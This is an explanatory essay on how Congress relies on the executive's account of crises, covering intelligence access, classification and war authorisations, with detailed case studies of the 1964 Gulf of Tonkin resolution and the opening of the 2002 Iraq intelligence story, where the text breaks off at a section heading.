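# Legislatures acting on the executive's account of a crisis: the Gulf of Tonkin, Iraq and AI emergencies

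## Why does a legislature depend on the executive's account of a crisis?

Under the US Constitution, Congress declares war and the president commands the armed forces. Before nearly every vote on war, the president has described the crisis to Congress and asked for authority or support, and Congress has sometimes answered within days. Members rarely have another account nearly as detailed as the executive's. Congress authorised force in August 1964, after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and again in October 2002, over Iraq's weapons programmes. Both times, the executive's account was wrong in important respects. An emergency caused by an artificial intelligence system might put a legislature in a similar position. The first evidence would probably be in the records of the developer, the company that trained and ran the system, and members would hear about it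 from the company or from officials it had briefed.

### Who collects the evidence

Nearly everyone who gathers evidence about a foreign crisis works for the executive. Ship captains report up the military chain of command, and diplomats cable home what foreign ministers have told them. Intelligence agencies recruit informants, take pictures from satellites and aircraft, and gather signals intelligence by intercepting communications and electronic emissions, such as a radio order to a patrol boat or the pulses of a radar set. Analysts weigh this raw material against other reports and write it up as "finished" intelligence. The most authoritative finished product in Washington is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), in which the US intelligence agencies jointly judge what is probably true or will probably happen, and record any dissents.

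*Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*, a December 2011 report by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, starts from the premise that intelligence belongs, in practice, to the president. The intelligence agencies are part of the executive branch, so the president can see everything they produce and can restrict what goes to Congress. This creates an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision holds evidence that the other cannot see or check. The number of documents each side sees accounts for only part of the asymmetry. Senior executive officials can also send analysts back with further questions, and they deal in person with the governments that the agencies are watching, which gives them more to judge a report against.

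The law reduces this dependence somewhat. A statute requires the executive to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and in 2004 Congress deleted a qualification that had let the head of intelligence share material only "where appropriate". The executive has still maintained that it need not hand over everything, and as of 2011 no such dispute had reached the courts. These requirements did not exist in 1964. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House in 1977, and according to a CIA article, Congress received little intelligence of any kind before the mid-1970s.

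### Who decides what is secret

Presidents have set the rules for classifying information by executive order since 1940. *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The agency that produces the information picks the level. A department asking members of Congress for support may therefore also be the one that decides which parts of its case they can discuss in public.

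Congress has some power over classified information, though it has seldom used it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), the Supreme Court has remarked that the president's authority comes from the role of commander in chief, and also that Congress could write its own classification procedures. Congress did so for nuclear secrets. Each chamber also has a procedure for publishing classified material against the president's wishes. The intelligence committee votes to disclose, the president has five days to object, and an objection can send the question to the whole chamber. By 2023 the House had apparently invoked its version once, in 2018, over a memorandum on surveillance during the 2016 election, and the president declassified the memorandum before the House had to vote. A Senate committee looking for records of Americans missing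 after the Vietnam War considered using the Senate's procedure but judged it unsuitable, because the committee would have needed to identify the documents in advance and already have them. That is a serious limitation in a crisis, when members may not know which documents exist.

### What reaches members

Members of Congress hold no security clearances, and any access they have to classified information comes with their office. They get most of their intelligence orally, in closed briefings where officials present the material and take questions. Cabinet secretaries and generals testify before committees, in open or closed session. Members may also receive a written summary or permission to read a document in a secure room.

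Congress receives plenty of intelligence reports, but it does not routinely see the material behind them. The CIA estimated that in 2004 it alone gave members more than 1,000 briefings and 4,000 publications. L. Britt Snider, a former counsel to a Senate intelligence inquiry whom the Congressional Research Service cites, found that nobody reads most of the finished reports sent to the intelligence committees. The executive generally withholds the identities of sources, the methods of collection, raw intelligence, and papers written for the president and a few senior officials, above all the President's Daily Brief. A member can therefore read what a source reported but cannot judge whether the source was in a position to know it.

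Officials give reasons for withholding sources and raw intelligence from Congress, some of them good. A leak can get an informant killed. A raw report from one person, read without context, may mislead a member more than a careful summary would. The intelligence committees have sometimes obtained such material. In the 1980s they got the names of certain sources while investigating CIA operations in Nicaragua, and on other occasions they have obtained raw intelligence to test judgments in a National Intelligence Estimate. But they had to ask, and presidents have refused. In 2002 George W. Bush declined to give the joint congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks an August 2001 article from the President's Daily Brief.

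The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) sets out the current conditions on access to classified documents that reach Congress. If a representative outside the House intelligence committee asks to see material the committee holds, it may grant full access, partial access, only a briefing, or nothing. The committee also decides whether the member may bring cleared staff or take notes, and the executive can ask it to limit access further. Each representative may have at most two cleared aides, and personal aides cannot hold the clearance needed for sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra controls. A member outside the committee may therefore have to read about a technical dispute over intercepts or missile parts without an expert of his or her own.

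In special circumstances, the executive briefs only the "Gang of Eight" on covert operations. These are the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. In October 2001 Bush, reportedly angry over leaks, ordered officials to limit classified and sensitive law-enforcement information in general to those eight people. He rescinded the order several days later, after negotiations with Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. As the episode illustrates, much of Congress's access depends on custom and bargaining, which take time.

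### Why presidents ask for a vote

Congress has formally declared war 11 times, in five wars, most recently in June 1942. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* explains that a declaration creates a state of war under international law and automatically brings into force many standby powers at home over trade, transport, communications, manufacturing and enemy aliens. An authorisation for use of military force (AUMF) is a narrower US law that permits the president to use force without a declaration of war. It does not appear to trigger the standby powers, but it does lift the limits that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets on how long a president may keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. Congress used this kind of law as early as 1798, when it authorised naval action against France, and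 again in 1802 against Tripoli.

Modern presidents usually welcome an AUMF while denying that they need one. Before the Gulf War of 1991, George H. W. Bush asked Congress for its "support", avoiding the word "authority", and when reporters asked whether he needed the resolution, he answered, "I don't think I need it." He had other reasons to want it, since a vote shows an adversary that the country is united and makes Congress share responsibility for what follows. But if the purpose of the vote is to display unity, a member who has doubts undermines that purpose by asking for more evidence or more time.

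An AUMF can also outlive the crisis that produced it, and correcting the account on which Congress voted does not repeal it. The Iraq authorisations of 1991 and 2002 stayed in force until Donald Trump signed their repeal on 18 December 2025 as part of a defence bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). In 2020, Trump had cited the 2002 law as his authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

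### The Formosa and Middle East resolutions

Dwight Eisenhower set the pattern of asking Congress for broad authority before an emergency. In January 1955 Communist China was shelling and capturing small islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, whose main base was Formosa, now Taiwan. In his request, preserved in the State Department's *Message From the President to the Congress, Washington, January 24, 1955*, Eisenhower wrote that as commander in chief he already had authority for "some of the actions" that might be needed. He still wanted a resolution so that China would not misjudge American resolve, and he wanted it before any attack on Formosa itself because "it would not be prudent to await the emergency before coming to the Congress." The House approved the measure the next day by 410 votes to 3, and the Senate followed on 28 January by 85 to 3. It authorised the president to use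 the armed forces "as he deems necessary" to protect Formosa and the nearby Pescadores islands, and was to expire when he reported that the area was reasonably secure.

A Lawfare article fairly describes this as a delegation of "vast discretion". Congress did have public evidence about the events of that month, since the fighting was open and Chinese radio had announced the aim of taking Formosa. But members gave up the chance to judge any new incident, because the president alone would decide what had happened and whether it called for force.

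Two years later Eisenhower asked for similar powers to defend Middle Eastern states against Communist aggression, and this time Congress argued. His request, as printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press under the title *PLAN FOR U.S. FORCES IN MIDDLE EAST* (1957), would have authorised him to use force "as he deems necessary". In February two Senate committees struck out the word "authorizing". The Harvard Crimson's *Revamped Resolution on Mideast Approved* reports Senator Hubert Humphrey's explanation that the new wording left Eisenhower responsible for starting any action, while serving notice that Congress supported him. Senate Democrats held that the Constitution already gave the president the power, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Eisenhower Seeks Support In Mideast*. Senators who were reluctant to grant open-ended authority therefore ended up implying that the president didn't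 need their authorisation.

The Senate passed the resolution by 72 to 19 (*Senate Resolution Warns Russia Against Middle East Aggression*, in the student paper), and the House gave final approval by 350 to 60 (*Congress Back U.S. Plan*, a dispatch in the Papers Past archive). *Public Law 85-7* (1957) commits the United States to being "prepared to use armed forces" for a country that requests help, "if the President determines the necessity thereof". Congress required the president to report every January and July, and the two chambers could end the resolution by a joint vote of their own. It set stricter conditions on money. Before spending any of the $200 million in aid under the new terms, the administration had to send several committees a report on the purpose and the recipient, and then wait fifteen days. Congress required no advance report or waiting period for the use of force.

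Eisenhower never took the country to war under either resolution. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Joint Resolution* (1957), he said the "unity of national purpose" reflected in the second resolution mattered more than its text. Both resolutions became more important later, when Lyndon Johnson's administration modelled its own request on them, as the Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) records. The Senate had debated the Middle East resolution for 13 days, but in 1964 it agreed to limit debate on the Tonkin Gulf resolution to three hours.

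### Four ways an account can mislead

People often say "Congress was lied to" about votes that went wrong, and they can mean several different things by it. These are easier to tell apart in an invented case, in which an explosion damages a navy supply ship off the coast of a hostile state and the defence minister asks parliament for authority to bomb that state's naval bases.

The minister may lie. For example, she may say that a missile hit the ship when she knows from the engineers' report that a fuel tank blew up.

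She may be honestly mistaken. The ship's radar operators report an incoming missile, every officer above them believes it, and so does she. A month later, divers find that the blast came from inside the hull.

An official may tell the legislature something true but leave out what matters. For example, she may report that another country's missile hit a ship without mentioning that the ship's crew had spent the previous night laying mines in that country's harbour.

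A minister may also state a judgment as a fact. Suppose a missile hits a ship, and analysts think a hostile government probably ordered the attack. They rely on one intercepted telephone call, and one agency disagrees. The minister tells parliament that the hostile government ordered it.

These four speeches would sound much alike to legislators, but different evidence would expose each one. A member who obtained the engineers' report would catch the falsehood, and one who read the analysts' paper would find the "probably" and the dissent. The omission is harder to detect, because every document about the missile could be accurate while the mines appear in a different file that nobody thought to request. The honest error is the hardest to detect, because no document the government holds contradicts it, and only a new inquiry or the passage of time will reveal it.

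Real accounts can mix all four, and it is sometimes hard to tell them apart. A minister who avoids reading the engineers' report because she likes the missile story is somewhere between lying and being mistaken, and investigators may never establish what she knew. Her state of mind matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame but less for the vote, since parliament authorises the same bombing whether she lied or was mistaken.

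Members of her parliament, like members of Congress in a real crisis, have to decide before the divers go down. If the account is true, delay may cost lives or encourage a second attack, which was Eisenhower's argument for acting early. If it is false, they may authorize a war that nobody can undo, under a law that stays in force after the truth comes out. They can refuse, wait, or grant less than the government wants, as Congress has sometimes done, but each choice requires them to judge how far to trust evidence they have not seen.

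## What was Congress told about the Gulf of Tonkin, and what had happened?

In the first week of August 1964, Lyndon Johnson's administration told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked American destroyers in international waters on 2 and 4 August, without provocation. The first attack was real, but the second almost certainly never happened. The destroyers spent that night firing at false radar contacts. Intercepts by the National Security Agency (NSA) had seemed to prove the second attack, but the agency has since released a study in which its own historian concluded that there was none. The claim that North Vietnam was unprovoked was also false. South Vietnamese crews had been shelling its coast under an American plan that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara knew about.

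### The raids and the patrols

The NSA historian Robert Hanyok wrote the fullest account of the signals intelligence, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which he published in a classified journal in 2001 and the agency released in 2005. It describes two American programmes that overlapped off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. The first, Operations Plan 34A, was a campaign of covert raids. The Defense Department planned them and supplied the training and equipment, and South Vietnamese crews, with some foreign mercenaries, took fast boats up the coast to shell radar stations and other installations. The planners kept Americans off the boats so that Washington could deny involvement. In the second programme, the US Navy sent destroyers on what it called Desoto patrols. Each ship carried a van lashed to the deck, where a dozen or more specialists listened for North Vietnamese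 radio traffic and radar. Captain John Herrick, who led the July patrol aboard the USS Maddox, had orders to find the coastal radars and watch the junk fleet for signs that it was carrying supplies south.

The two programmes were connected, although they had different commanders and, as far as Hanyok could establish, no joint planning beyond warnings to the destroyers to keep clear of the raids. In early July General William Westmoreland, the US commander in South Vietnam, asked for more intelligence on the defences at the places his raiders were about to hit, and the Pacific command responded with a new directive for a patrol. Staff at American listening posts in the region had also been told that the patrol was meant to stimulate North Vietnamese reactions as well as record them.

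On the night of 30 July, four raiding boats shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. Herrick saw boats retreating south the next morning as the Maddox headed to her station. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the crew later told NSA headquarters that they had not known about the raid on Hon Me.

### The attack of 2 August

On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats left Hon Me in pursuit of the Maddox. Herrick had hours of warning, because American stations had been intercepting North Vietnamese naval messages since the previous night. A shore command at Port Wallut apparently told the boats to attack. About two hours earlier, naval headquarters in Haiphong had written an order forbidding the squadron to fight by day, but that order went out late. At about 3:05 in the afternoon the Maddox fired three warning shots. The boats kept coming, and their torpedoes missed. The destroyer's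 guns and four jets from the aircraft carrier Ticonderoga damaged all three boats, and four sailors died on one of them. A single machine-gun bullet hit the Maddox.

Johnson sent Hanoi a protest note, added a second destroyer, the USS Turner Joy, and ordered the patrol to continue. McNamara later said that officials had thought a local commander might have miscalculated or acted on impulse. On 3 August, he and Johnson discussed the attack by telephone (University of Virginia Press, *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 3 August 1964*). The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes McNamara on the tape as saying of the raids that there was "no question but what that had bearing on it", and that the arrival of a destroyer in the same area soon afterwards had "undoubtedly led them to connect the two events".

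The raiders went out again that night and shelled a radar station at Vinh Son. North Vietnam protested and wrongly accused the two destroyers of taking part.

### 4 August, hour by hour

Washington was eleven hours behind the Gulf, so news of the night action arrived during the working day. The times that follow are Washington's.

At 7:15 a.m. a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent an urgent warning of a possible North Vietnamese operation against the patrol that night. By 8:40 Herrick had told his superiors that he expected torpedo boats to attack. He took the ships further out to sea, where rain squalls cut visibility and the waves reached six feet. The Maddox's long-range air-search radar and the Turner Joy's fire-control radar were both out of order.

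Soon after 9:00 the Maddox picked up contacts more than forty miles away and then lost them. At 10:34 another appeared about five nautical miles off, closing at nearly 40 knots, and at 10:40 Herrick reported that he had opened fire. For most of the next two hours, contacts appeared and disappeared on the screens from every direction. The crews counted more than twenty torpedoes and perhaps thirteen boats, and they fired about 370 shells. Pilots flew to the spots where the radar showed boats, dropped flares and found nothing. Commander James Stockdale flew low over the area for more than ninety minutes and later said he had seen nothing but "black water and American firepower".

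The shooting stopped at about 12:35 p.m. At 1:27 a cable from Herrick reached Washington: "Review of action makes many reported contacts and torpedoes fired appear doubtful." He blamed freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators, noted that nobody on the Maddox had seen a boat, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He and his officers had worked out that the sonar was probably picking up the ships' own propellers whenever they turned hard. But he still maintained that there had been a battle. At 2:48 he cabled that he was "certain that original ambush was bonafide" and that witnesses had seen lights pass close to the Maddox.

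By mid-afternoon Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases. At 4:08 McNamara asked Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, "Was there a possibility that there had been no attack?" Sharp said there was a slight possibility, and asked McNamara to hold the strike until they had a definite indication of what had happened. At 3:33 the NSA had issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, which included the words "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". The translation satisfied Sharp, who told General David Burchinal, the director of the Joint Staff, at 5:23 that it "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara then let the strikes go ahead.

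Late that afternoon McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing in the attack. Two were sightings from the destroyers, one of a searchlight and one of lights on a boat's bridge. The other three depended on the same NSA translation. Two were claims taken from it, that a North Vietnamese boat had fired on American aircraft and that two boats had been "sacrificed". The last was Sharp's own judgment, which also relied on the translation.

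Johnson told congressional leaders at the White House that there had been a second unprovoked attack and that he would retaliate. At 11:36 p.m. he announced the strikes on television, a few minutes after the first aircraft had left the Ticonderoga. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two of the planes. One pilot was killed and the other was captured. According to the National Archives' *Tonkin Gulf Resolution (1964)*, McNamara did not report Herrick's doubts to Johnson. The administration did not share them with Congress either, according to the Senate Historical Office. The omission was serious because it concealed that the commander at the scene had asked for time to check.

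### What the resolution authorised

Johnson's request reached Congress on 5 August. The administration had written the resolution, and the chairmen of the two foreign affairs committees introduced it on its behalf, according to the Pentagon's secret history of the war. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, had prepared a draft in June, but Johnson had shelved it, fearing that it would spoil the image of moderation he was cultivating for the November election.

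Congress declared in the preamble that North Vietnamese naval units had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships lawfully present in international waters, as part of a "deliberate and systematic campaign of aggression". In Section 1 it approved the president's determination "to take all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" on US forces "and to prevent further aggression". In Section 2 it said the United States was prepared, "as the President determines, to take all necessary steps", including armed force, to help any member or protocol state of the Southeast Asia Collective Defense Treaty that asked for help defending its freedom. South Vietnam was a protocol state, which meant that the treaty's members had undertaken to protect it although it had not signed.

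Only the resolution's preamble depended on what had happened in the Gulf. Senators who voted for the resolution because of the reported attack of 4 August gave the president powers he could use elsewhere in the region, at his own discretion, even if nobody fired on an American ship again.

Section 3 set no end date for the resolution, which would expire when the president determined that the peace and security of the area was "reasonably assured". Congress could also end it earlier by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that the president cannot veto. It had reserved the same power for itself in 1957. Congress repealed the law in January 1971.

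### McNamara's testimony

McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, appeared at a closed joint hearing of the Senate's Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees at 9 a.m. on 6 August, according to the State Department's *297. Editorial Note*. The hearing lasted just over an hour and a half. Wayne Morse, a Democrat from Oregon, was the only senator to challenge the account. A Pentagon officer had tipped him off about the raids, and he asked whether North Vietnam might have seen them as a provocation.

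The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes McNamara's testimony that the Navy had "played absolutely no part in" South Vietnam's operations and "was not aware of" them, "if there were any".

What McNamara had told Johnson on 3 August shows that this was a lie. He believed that North Vietnam had connected the raids with the destroyer. By adding "if there were any", he also suggested that he could not say whether raids had taken place, although he had described one to the president, including the rough number of rounds. The CIA director, John McCone, shared McNamara's private view and had told Johnson at a National Security Council meeting on 4 August that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their offshore islands".

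McNamara's claim that the Navy "was not aware of" the raids is harder to classify. It may well have been true of the officers aboard the Maddox on 30 July, but it was untrue of the Navy as a whole. Naval commanders in the Pacific had considered the risk that the patrol and the raids would run into each other, and on 3 August the destroyers had advice to avoid the waters where the raiders would be. McNamara may not have known this, so he could have made the claim by mistake.

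The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution* says the witnesses also called the patrol routine while secretly knowing that the Maddox was supporting the raids. Hanyok found a weaker connection, but the Maddox was there to eavesdrop, partly to gather information that the raids' planners could use. The phrase "routine patrol" misled senators by omission because it gave no hint of either fact. Officials in Washington also didn't mention that while the destroyers were firing on 4 August, another group of raiders was at sea on its way to shell the island of Hon Matt, and that the Joint Chiefs approved an urgent order recalling it.

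Two smaller claims concern the first attack. The administration insisted that the North Vietnamese boats had fired first, and never reported the three warning shots from the Maddox. Hanyok does not establish whether McNamara had heard of the shots, so this may have been an omission or an honest error. The word "deliberately" in the preamble presented a judgment as fact. American intercepts had shown contradictory orders on 2 August, and officials had suspected that a local commander was responsible. A second attack would have made the first look more like policy, but that inference was only as strong as the evidence that the second attack had happened.

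"I think I finally shut him up," McNamara told Johnson about Morse afterwards, in a call that the University of Virginia Press has transcribed. He said he had "just absolutely denied" that the destroyers were there to back up the raiding boats. He could honestly deny that, since the two programmes did not operate together, but his denial left open the broader question of provocation. In the same call, Johnson complained that Senator Hubert Humphrey had gone on television and attributed the attacks to the raids. At a press conference later that day, McNamara said he knew of no clashes between the North and South Vietnamese navies. The government did not publish the committees' discussion with him until 1966, and then with deletions.

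### The debate and the votes

The committee approved the resolution 14 to 1, with Morse opposed. J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, took it to the Senate floor the same afternoon. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky asked him whether it would let the president use force that could lead to war without a declaration from Congress. Fulbright conceded it would. He said he and his colleagues hoped the president would not use the power arbitrarily, and that Johnson usually consulted congressional leaders, though "he does not have to do that". He also assured the Senate the government's policy was still not to expand the war.

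Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin wanted that assurance in the text, and McGraw Hill's *The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and the U.S. Senate Debate* lists him with Morse as an objector. He proposed an amendment declaring that the United States would continue to limit itself to aid, training and military advice, and would try to avoid direct military involvement. Fulbright replied that this seemed to him an accurate statement of the president's policy, but he would not accept it because changing the text would mean a conference with the House and a delay. The Senate therefore voted on the broad wording, and the limit appeared only in Fulbright's description of what Johnson intended.

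Ernest Gruening of Alaska called the resolution an authorisation for "escalation unlimited", and Morse called it "a historic mistake", according to Vassar College's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*. They were the only senators to vote against it. On 7 August the Senate passed it by 88 to 2 and the House by 416 to 0, according to the State Department's *308. Editorial Note*. The History Place's *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* wrongly gives the Senate vote as 98 to 2.

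E. W. Kenworthy reported in the New York Times article *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege* that the House debated for forty minutes and the Senate for nine hours over two days. The nine hours presumably include time outside the three-hour limit that the senators had agreed. Johnson signed the resolution on 10 August, six days after the night it was chiefly about.

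### How the intercepts became proof

Sightings and sonar reports from 4 August contradicted each other, so officials relied on signals intelligence to judge whether an attack had occurred. Hanyok later found 59 reports, translations and other documents from 3 to 6 August related to the supposed attack. The NSA's October 1964 chronology of the crisis used six of them. These included a mistaken report of boats massing on 3 August, the warnings from Phu Bai, the "sacrificed two ships" translation, and a message thought to be about combat plans for 5 August that was actually about salvage.

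The other 53 would have given a different picture. They included reports that the North Vietnamese navy was mainly trying that night to recover two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August. All the boats that the Marines at Phu Bai had named in their warning were involved in that work. The warning rested on part of an intercepted message that mentioned no target, and on a Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, that can mean military operations, a march or a movement. Analysts at a Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, read the same message as an instruction about refuelling. They gave it a low priority, and their version went out two hours after the shooting had stopped. At 10:40 a.m., just as Herrick was reporting that he had opened fire, Phu Bai analysts reported that the damaged torpedo boats were to be towed to port.

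The lack of other North Vietnamese signals also suggests that there was no attack on 4 August. On 2 August American stations had heard the North Vietnamese track the Maddox, send orders from shore and talk between boats. On 4 August they heard no orders to attack, and they detected no North Vietnamese radar during the supposed battle. The North Vietnamese had last known the destroyers' accurate position hours earlier. Torpedo boats from the nearest base would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, about 40 per cent above their top speed, to arrive in time. On 6 August, the day of McNamara's testimony, the NSA urgently asked the listening team on the Maddox for any intercept that proved the attack. The team replied within five hours that it had none.

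The translation that persuaded Sharp contained several errors. San Miguel had intercepted two North Vietnamese messages a few minutes apart. In the first, the sender reported shooting at American planes and having "sacrificed two comrades". In the second, he passed on a sighting of enemy aircraft falling into the sea. Analysts at NSA headquarters combined the two messages into one and changed "comrades" to "ships". The Vietnamese words are quite different (*dong chi* for comrade, *tau* for boat). Nobody can say how the change happened, because the original text is missing from the agency's archive.

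The analysts also left out the time at which the Vietnamese had filed the first message, 11:42 a.m. in Washington. That was barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire and most of an hour before they stopped. Someone had to draft the message, encrypt it by hand and probably relay it before then, so its contents must date from about the start of the action or earlier. Hanyok concludes that the two comrades were probably casualties of 2 August, and that the second message described American flares and star shells seen from far off. But the translation showed only its own release time, 3:33 p.m., and officials took it for a report on the battle that had just ended.

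Some of the analysts had been unsure. One linguist remembered the problem as "Was this, or was this not?" They connected the message with that night's action because the times overlapped. Hanyok compares this decision to tossing a coin. The NSA left the analysts' doubts out of its summaries. In one issued on 6 August, it claimed that intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought a preplanned action. It based this partly on a line saying that "Khoai", probably the torpedo squadron's commander, "had met the enemy". The original was an instruction about what one boat should do when it met the enemy.

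Hanyok puts most of the blame on people inside the NSA. He regards the first warning and the first translation as analytic errors, but says that from late on 4 August staff deliberately skewed the summaries to support the claim that there had been an attack, which they believed. He found no conspiracy and no manufactured intercepts. The U.S. Naval Institute article overstates his findings when it says he concluded that some signals were falsified. He is somewhat inconsistent about pressure from officials. He thinks they were probably pressing the agency for proof, yet he rejects the idea that the staff gave the administration the answer it wanted. He separately faults the administration for using its information very selectively.

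### The dispute inside the NSA

The agency released a rebuttal in 2006 along with more of the documents. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, its director of policy and records, accepted that there had been no attack on 4 August, though he thought the intercepts alone could not prove it. He denied that anyone had skewed or withheld them. He wrote that the NSA sent its reports promptly to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that analysts were struggling to reconcile the intercepts with the ships' reports and were in no position to contradict eyewitnesses. He added that Johnson knew about the uncertainty between "comrades" and "boats", since he mentioned it in his memoirs. Giles described the October chronology as an internal history that few people read, and suggested that the agency had destroyed the missing text as a matter of routine.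 He argued that the air strikes were based mainly on the eyewitness accounts, and quoted McNamara telling a Senate committee in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered point by point. He wrote that the words about the deciding factor were Senator Stuart Symington's. Symington was offering McNamara a way out of awkward questions, and McNamara only agreed with him. The missing papers included a numbered translation and other finished material of a kind that the agency had kept for the rest of the crisis. The chronology grew out of a proposal for a joint inquiry with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hanyok also argued that the experts who told Johnson "comrades" might mean boats had misread the Vietnamese, and that they could have checked the original text.

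Hanyok has much stronger evidence about the air strikes. McNamara was holding the order at 4:08 because the eyewitness reports were shaky, and Sharp's call to Burchinal shows what changed their minds. The two men disagree less than they seem to about whether the NSA withheld evidence. The NSA rebuttal is right that the agency did not keep the contradictory reports from officials. At 9:30 p.m. on 4 August, two hours before Johnson's broadcast, NSA analysts reported that the boats named in the original warning seemed not to have been involved. But the analysts then suggested, without any intercept to support it, that other boats from a southern base had attacked instead. Officials could have found the contrary evidence by comparing individual reports, but the summaries directed attention away from it.

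### The case that an attack occurred

Some of the men who were there have always maintained that they fought a real enemy. Lloyd Vasey, who was chief of staff to the commander of the Seventh Fleet in 1964, made their case in Proceedings (2010), the Naval Institute's magazine. He cited four men on the Turner Joy who saw a torpedo wake pass the ship, and five on her signal bridge who signed statements that they had seen a searchlight. Four others saw the outline of a boat against the flares and sketched it. Their drawings matched a North Vietnamese torpedo boat, although none of the four had seen a picture of one. Two pilots reported gun flashes and a fast, winding wake ahead of the Maddox. Vasey also relied on Herrick's second cable, and on a staff officer's chart that combined the two ships' logs and showed the contacts lining up. He thought it implausible that so many trained witnesses could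 all be wrong, and criticised Hanyok for dismissing them in favour of intercepts.

This testimony deserves more weight than it usually gets, but it does not outweigh the other evidence. The witnesses had been told by their ships' officers to expect an attack, and it was dark, with star shells bursting and both destroyers turning at high speed. The Turner Joy's sonar never detected a torpedo. By Hanyok's account, at the most important moment the two ships were tracking objects with different headings, distances and speeds, which the Navy later treated as one. Vasey also quotes McNamara's statement that intelligence had identified the squadron commander and his boat as taking part on 4 August. The commander, whose name was probably Khoai, was supervising the salvage.

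Two later pieces of evidence also suggest that there was no attack on 4 August. On 6 August the North Vietnamese navy sent out a summary of its recent fighting, which American stations intercepted. It covered the battle of 2 August and the air strikes of 5 August, though the navy had suffered heavy losses in both, but mentioned nothing on the night of the 4th. Then on 18 September two other destroyers in the Gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. A search the next day found no wreckage or oil, and this time Johnson did not retaliate.

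Johnson and McNamara were most likely making an honest mistake when they told congressional leaders on 4 August that there had been a second attack. The NSA had already made the same mistake. But they were at fault for sounding so certain. They had pieced together a judgment in an afternoon from confused sightings and one bad translation, and they presented it to Congress as an established fact, leaving out Herrick's cable. A few days after the vote, Johnson remarked that the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish", which suggests that he had come to doubt the attack but doesn't show when.

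## What was Congress told about Iraq in 2002, and what did the intelligence say?

In October 2002 Congress authorised a war with Iraq after the US intelligence agencies told members that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed he was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Both judgements were wrong, and search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme after the invasion of March 2003. Members had about a month to examine the case for war, compared with two days in 1964. They could read a classified paper that recorded many of the agencies' doubts, but few read all of it. The CIA also published an unclassified version that left out many of those doubts.

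### The timetable

The administration began preparing its public case months before Congress asked for a formal assessment. According to *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Los Angeles Times' account of the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report, the National Security Council asked in May 2002 for an unclassified white paper on Iraq's banned weapons. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian Prados (2008) published a July 2002 draft of the paper that has the same illustrations as the final version and much of the same argument.

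By early September 2002 the intelligence agencies had still not written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000. On 5 September George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the White House had not requested an NIE. Bob Graham, the Florida Democrat who chaired the committee, wrote in a 2005 article, excerpted in The American Spectator's *Graham Destroys Dems*, that he was "stunned". On 8 September Vice President Dick Cheney said on NBC that "we do know, with absolute certainty" that Iraq was acquiring the equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb.

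Four senators then requested an estimate in writing, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. Richard Durbin wrote to Tenet on 9 September and also asked for an unclassified summary for the public. Graham wrote on the 10th, asking the agencies to cover Iraq's army, the effect of an American attack on neighbouring countries, and Saddam's likely response. Dianne Feinstein told Bush on the 13th that an estimate was vital to any resolution that might come before the Senate, and Carl Levin wrote on the 17th. At a hearing that day, Richard Lugar remarked that the president had not had the benefit of an NIE either. Tenet replied, "I see the President every morning, six days a week," which meant that Bush needed the document less than the senators did.

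The agencies finished the 92-page estimate in about three weeks, although such papers usually take months. Several analysts told the committee that the rush had hurt its quality. One, from the State Department, disagreed with a judgment about unmanned aircraft but never recorded a dissent, and he said this was because of "the speed of the process". Officials then merged the white paper they already had with declassified parts of the NIE, and the CIA released the result on 4 October. This was the unclassified summary Durbin had requested, but much of it came from the white paper, which the administration had ordered four months before he wrote. The House voted on 10 October and the Senate just after midnight on the 11th.

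### Three claims in two versions

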